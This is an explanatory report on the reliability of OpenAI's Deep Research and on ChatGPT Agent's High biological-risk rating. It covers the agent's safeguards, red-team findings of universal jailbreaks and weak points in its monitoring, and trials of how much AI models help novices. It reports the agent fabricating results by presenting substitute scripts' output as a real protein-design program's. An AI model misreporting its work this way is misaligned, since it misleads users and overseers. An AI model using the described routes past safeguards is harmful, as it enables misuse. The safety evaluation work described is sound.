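Lee tested the product more systematically in Understanding AI's *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research*. Nineteen readers, including an antitrust lawyer and a mechanical engineer, each sent him a difficult question from their own field. He sent each of them two reports, one from OpenAI's product and one from Google's competing product, without saying which was which. Sixteen preferred OpenAI's, and seven rated it at or near the level of an experienced professional. Most thought a person would need at least ten hours to produce something comparable.

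One of the seven was a retired architect who asked for a building-code checklist for a large school. When the model hit a paywall at the organization that writes the codes, it pieced together a 15,000-word checklist from public documents, including some from Arkansas, Nevada, California and Washington. The architect thought it was better than an intern's work. The model was resourceful here, but a less experienced reader might not realize what the checklist was missing from the paywalled code.

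Willison considered this the hardest kind of error to catch. Readers can find most invented facts by checking the citations, but they can't easily tell when the searches missed an important detail. He also warned that headings, citations and confident arguments could lead readers to mistake the tool's output for the work of a researcher with a PhD.

*OpenAI Deep Research* (2025), by FutureSearch, a company that evaluates AI research tools, describes six of the tool's failures. Asked for a complete table of the security firm Check Point's products, Deep Research listed only 34 of a possible 45, with no obvious sign that the rest were missing. On another question, it reported that the best AI agent on a hacking benchmark had scored 17.5%, when the correct figure was 34.5%. FutureSearch chose which failures to publish, so they don't show how often the tool fails.

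A user quoted by Mowshowitz estimated that about 10% of a report on his specialty was nonsense that a non-expert would not recognize. Mowshowitz thought the tool suited shopping research well, since a buyer can check the details before paying and a few missing options do little harm.

Independent tests suggest that roughly a fifth of Deep Research's citations did not support the statements attached to them. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had AI research tools write reports on 100 expert-designed tasks, then used another model to check each statement against the page it cited. OpenAI's citations supported the statements 78% of the time, the lowest rate among four dedicated research agents. Perplexity's agent had the highest of the four, at 90%, but OpenAI's reports contained more supported citations on average, about 41 compared with 31.

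*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar 79% for a later version running on GPT-5. Only 12.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any of its listed sources, by far the lowest share among the research agents tested. But 55% of its answers to debate questions gave only one side. The study's automated judge agreed only moderately with human checkers, so small differences between systems mean little.

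*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked 4,121 links from OpenAI's Deep Research and found that 10.1% did not work. About a third of these, or 3.5% of all the links, had no copy in a large web archive and had probably never existed. The others were real pages that had gone offline, possibly after Deep Research cited them. Google's agent apparently invented 13.3% of its links.

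Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents in a common setup. The leading commercial models nearly always gave working links to relevant pages, but those pages supported the cited facts only 39% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48%. The test required a citation at the end of a passage to support every uncited sentence before it. This standard is strict, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 78%.

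More searching made the citations worse. GPT-5.4's factual accuracy on this test fell from 79% to 17% as the limit on its tool calls rose from 2 to 150. OpenAI had reported at launch that Deep Research solved more expert-level tasks when it could browse more. These results can both be true, because reading more pages improves the chance of finding an answer but makes it harder to track which page each claim came from.

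Omissions are harder to measure, but differences between repeated runs offer some evidence. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. In a typical pair of reports, only about one in eight of the organizations, products and other named items appeared in both, and the two reports shared about 1% of their sources. The study covers one question and a competitor's product, so the numbers may not apply to OpenAI's agent. But if OpenAI's agent varies similarly, a single report could leave out much of what a second run would find, and asking the same question twice would be a simple way to reveal some of the gaps.

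## Why ChatGPT Agent was treated as a High biological risk

ChatGPT Agent was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, and called the decision precautionary.

OpenAI treated the agent as High risk because small gains were adding up. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, as it had warned in February, and the agent was slightly more capable. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, each gain would look minor, and a model could eventually pass the threshold without any one launch causing alarm.

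In the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Nolan (2025) quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defending the decision. Barak thought releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible." He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on the scarcity of the necessary knowledge and laboratory skills. He thought an agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap.

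### Mixed evidence

OpenAI and its partners ran many of the capability tests on a "helpful-only" version of the agent to see what the model could do without its usual refusals.

ChatGPT Agent scored no higher than earlier models on the virology troubleshooting test that OpenAI had also given Deep Research. Those earlier models all beat the human average of 40%. On the test of flawed laboratory protocols, ChatGPT Agent got the best score of any model OpenAI tested but fell short of the scientists' median of 42%. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for a version of o3 on the same questions, then lowered the figure after further efforts to remove contamination. A separate set of unpublished questions covered practical know-how that rarely appears in print. Every model tested beat the 80th-percentile expert on these questions, but none beat the experts' consensus answers.

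Eight staff members of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also tested the helpful-only agent. They found it roughly equal to o3 on tasks that need little searching and better on tasks that require combining many sources. It improved most clearly on ten questions that depend on a thorough search of the scientific literature, answering four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 over ten runs.

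SecureBio had deliberately chosen questions that o3 usually gets wrong, so this result shows where the agent was strongest but is weak evidence of how much better it was at biology in general. The sample is also small, and a model with o3's success rate would get four or more right about one time in twenty.

The agent did no better than o3 on 15 hard virology questions. It scored below o3 on two other sets, but partway through testing it began answering after a single short step of reasoning, without its usual searches and code, so those scores probably understate its ability.

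The agent also fabricated results. When it couldn't install a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as if it came from the real program. o3 had done the same after similar failures. These fabrications make the agent less useful to an attacker, especially a novice, who would have trouble noticing them.

Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours probing the agent for dangerous knowledge. They found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models, including to obscure publications, and that it could do background research, design experiments and give practical advice in response to a single request. They judged that this made the path to harm clearer.

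OpenAI separately asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each testing the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. Its answers to knowledge questions approached those of a specialist, but it was less reliable at operating software or carrying out a series of steps.

The experts thought graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields would benefit most from the agent, because they already have laboratory experience and judgment. An undergraduate with some biology would still lack practical skills. The agent also gave wrong details that could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who kept going despite these problems.

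These results fit a model near the High threshold better than one clearly past it. The threshold concerns novices, but the experts judged that people with training would benefit most. OpenAI's safeguards address both groups, including a scenario in which a model helps experts create, modify and deploy known threats.

If caution was right for ChatGPT Agent in July, it may well have been right for o3, which OpenAI had released in April without a High rating. The two models performed about equally on most of the biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that o3, then the leading reasoning model, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. OpenAI had not explained why it was confident that o3 stayed below the threshold.

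### The layers of protection

OpenAI based its safeguards on the assumption that an attacker would need the agent's help repeatedly over weeks or months. It therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests.

OpenAI divided biological content into three groups. Help with weapons is always prohibited. For high-risk "dual-use" content, which could be used in medicine or in an attack, the agent may give only a general answer without actionable detail. It may explain ordinary science freely.

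The model's own training is the first layer. OpenAI tested the agent on difficult prompts written by red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, and it responded safely to 87.9% of them. The smaller o4-mini, which OpenAI did not rate High, responded safely to 77.9%. On risky prompts resembling those from real users, the agent's rate was 96.9%.

Two automated systems then check the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, its tool use and its final answers. A fast classifier first detects whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies it into one of the three groups and determines whether the user may see it. The classifier had a recall of 96.0%, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set. About 35% of the reasoning model's alarms on that set were false, so it would block some legitimate researchers'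 work.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the layers fail together. Out of 1,000 of the red teamers' prompts, the model would answer 121 unsafely. The classifier would pass about 116 of those to the monitor, which would block about 97. The remaining 24, or 2.4% of the original prompts, would get through:

(1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

This assumes that the layers fail independently, so that a prompt that gets past the model's training is no more likely than any other to get past the monitor. But the model and the monitor are both language models, so a disguise that makes a request look harmless to one may also work on the other. Attackers can also look for methods that get past both layers and keep refining them. In the worst case, every prompt that got past the model's training would also get past the monitor, and the failure rate would be 12.1%.

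The estimate is also uncertain because OpenAI measured the three rates on different sets of examples. The monitor's set included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of it, so the monitor might do better than 83.8% on ordinary attacks.

Even at a 2.4% failure rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 91% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. One answer is far from enough to make a weapon, but the risk from repeated attempts is why OpenAI also bans accounts. Automated systems and human reviewers look for users who seek help with biological threats, and OpenAI may report extreme cases to the police.

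OpenAI tested this process on two days of red-team traffic. All the testers active on those days were queued for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The test is encouraging, but OpenAI did not report whether the process would also catch someone who spread requests over many accounts.

OpenAI set up a team to quickly reproduce and fix attacks that still succeed. It also offered selected researchers a bug bounty for finding a universal jailbreak, and planned a "trusted access" program that would give vetted scientists detailed answers on dual-use topics while blocking help with weapons.

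### Three separate attacks on the safeguards

Several groups tried to break these protections before the launch, and some press coverage combined their results. VentureBeat, for example, merged numbers from three different groups when it described 16 security researchers with PhDs who had 40 hours to test the agent and found seven universal exploits. The online edition of the system card names the organizations involved but no individual testers, unlike the cards for Operator and Deep Research.

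The 16 people with PhDs were experienced red teamers with training relevant to biosafety. They tested an early version of the product and made 110 submissions they considered unsafe. They flagged another 69 that seemed safe but deserved a closer look, including 25 cases where the agent had been needlessly cautious. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content, but it didn't say how many fell into each group.

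FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, did the 40 hours of testing over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some of the defenses but not all. FAR.AI concluded that the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way. But it warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. This is a more specific version of the problem with the 2.4% estimate, since an attack that disabled the monitoring would weaken much of the defense at once.

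The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found the seven universal attacks. It began with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and repair, it found attacks that OpenAI could later reproduce in early versions of ChatGPT Agent. The institute had help that a real attacker would not have, including the text of OpenAI's policies and the monitors' private reasoning. OpenAI patched all seven attacks before launch but had not yet reported the results of the institute's retest of the updated system.

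That September, in the post that also described CAISI's findings, OpenAI said the institute had continued testing through the release of GPT-5 in August and had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of these described settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering any checks, a flaw that testers could easily miss if they tested the model and the monitor separately.

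According to OpenAI, the institute believed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the intensive testing, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many warnings. Ordinary monitoring would probably detect such an attacker and eventually lead to a ban. This is good evidence that attacks had become harder, but the institute's testers worked with bans switched off, so they did not directly test whether an attacker would be banned.

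### Can the agent help a novice?

OpenAI also ran a trial with people playing novice attackers. The main participants were contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes with 10 to 15 written answers. They used search engines and other ordinary resources for one quiz and had ChatGPT Agent available for the other. The questions were about producing either anthrax or the toxin abrin.

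| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference, with approximate 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% | +5.8 points (−3 to +15) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% | −0.9 points (−13 to +11) |

OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect, a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On these quizzes, 0.6 corresponds to an improvement of roughly 13 to 16 percentage points.

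The results make an effect that large unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. On the abrin quiz, for example, the data are consistent with a true gain of ten points. Such a gain could matter if many people tried, or if one person used the agent for much longer than an hour.

The participants also used the product with its safeguards on, so the trial tested whether the protections kept novices from getting much help. It couldn't show how much the underlying model would have helped without them. OpenAI cited the trial as evidence that users were unlikely to piece together dangerous information from many harmless-looking requests. An hour-long quiz is weak evidence of that, since OpenAI's own threat model assumes weeks or months of effort.

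Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it.

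So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely for those models and users.

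The participants' experience helps explain why good test scores did not turn into laboratory success. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to learn from text.

AI helped novices far more with work at a computer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology tasks as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with the novices, so the novices were not using them to their full ability. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

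The two studies are compatible because AI can supply much of an expert's knowledge without supplying the skill to use it in a laboratory. This supports Barak's concern about knowledge, but it also suggests that removing the knowledge barrier would not by itself enable an untrained person to build a weapon. Neither study tested ChatGPT Agent, and both relied mainly on models that are now more than a year old.

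### What OpenAI left unanswered

OpenAI had argued that its earlier models were not capable enough to cause severe biological harm. ChatGPT Agent might be, so the company based its case for release on safeguards that it said would prevent such harm. Keren Gu, an OpenAI safety researcher quoted by VentureBeat, said that safeguards had "become an operational requirement".

Anyone who stole the model could run it without the monitors or account bans, so the case for release also depends on strong security. In the system card, OpenAI only briefly describes its access controls, monitoring and dedicated security teams. It doesn't say explicitly whether it had met the security standard its framework sets for High models. Some secrecy is reasonable here, but it leaves outsiders unable to check OpenAI's security.

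The card also reports no tests for misalignment, such as whether the agent would deceive its developers or pursue its own goals, though OpenAI had published such tests for earlier models. The biological safeguards address a different danger, in which the user means harm but the model follows its training.

Teran discussed the safeguards in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. She praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence and for publishing so much about its outside testing. But she asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet scientists for trusted access, and how quickly it could detect and stop a malicious user. The UK institute's later work partly answers the question about jailbreaks. Detection speed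 is harder for outsiders to judge because they can't see the attempts OpenAI misses.

### How OpenAI rated later models

This precaution became standard practice at OpenAI, which also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry in August 2025, again without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. The AI Agent Index, a catalog of agent products, quotes OpenAI's assessment that a ChatGPT model "remains on the cusp" of being able to help a novice in this way. OpenAI had used the same phrase in February, when it still rated Deep Research Medium. The later High ratings therefore partly reflect a greater willingness to act under uncertainty.

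By November 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model GPT-6.2 Sol High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Both were rated Critical in cybersecurity, a level GPT-6 Astra had been the first to reach in September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers tests of the High and Critical thresholds in separate sections.

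SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reported that the model scored about 61% on its virology test, compared with 21.6% for experts. That was only about three points above GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability. The report's most important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the biology classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the safety screening of DNA orders. Earlier models had refused all of them.

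The classifiers still blocked every such request in the versions with full safeguards, so SecureBio would have missed the gap if it had tested only those versions. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.
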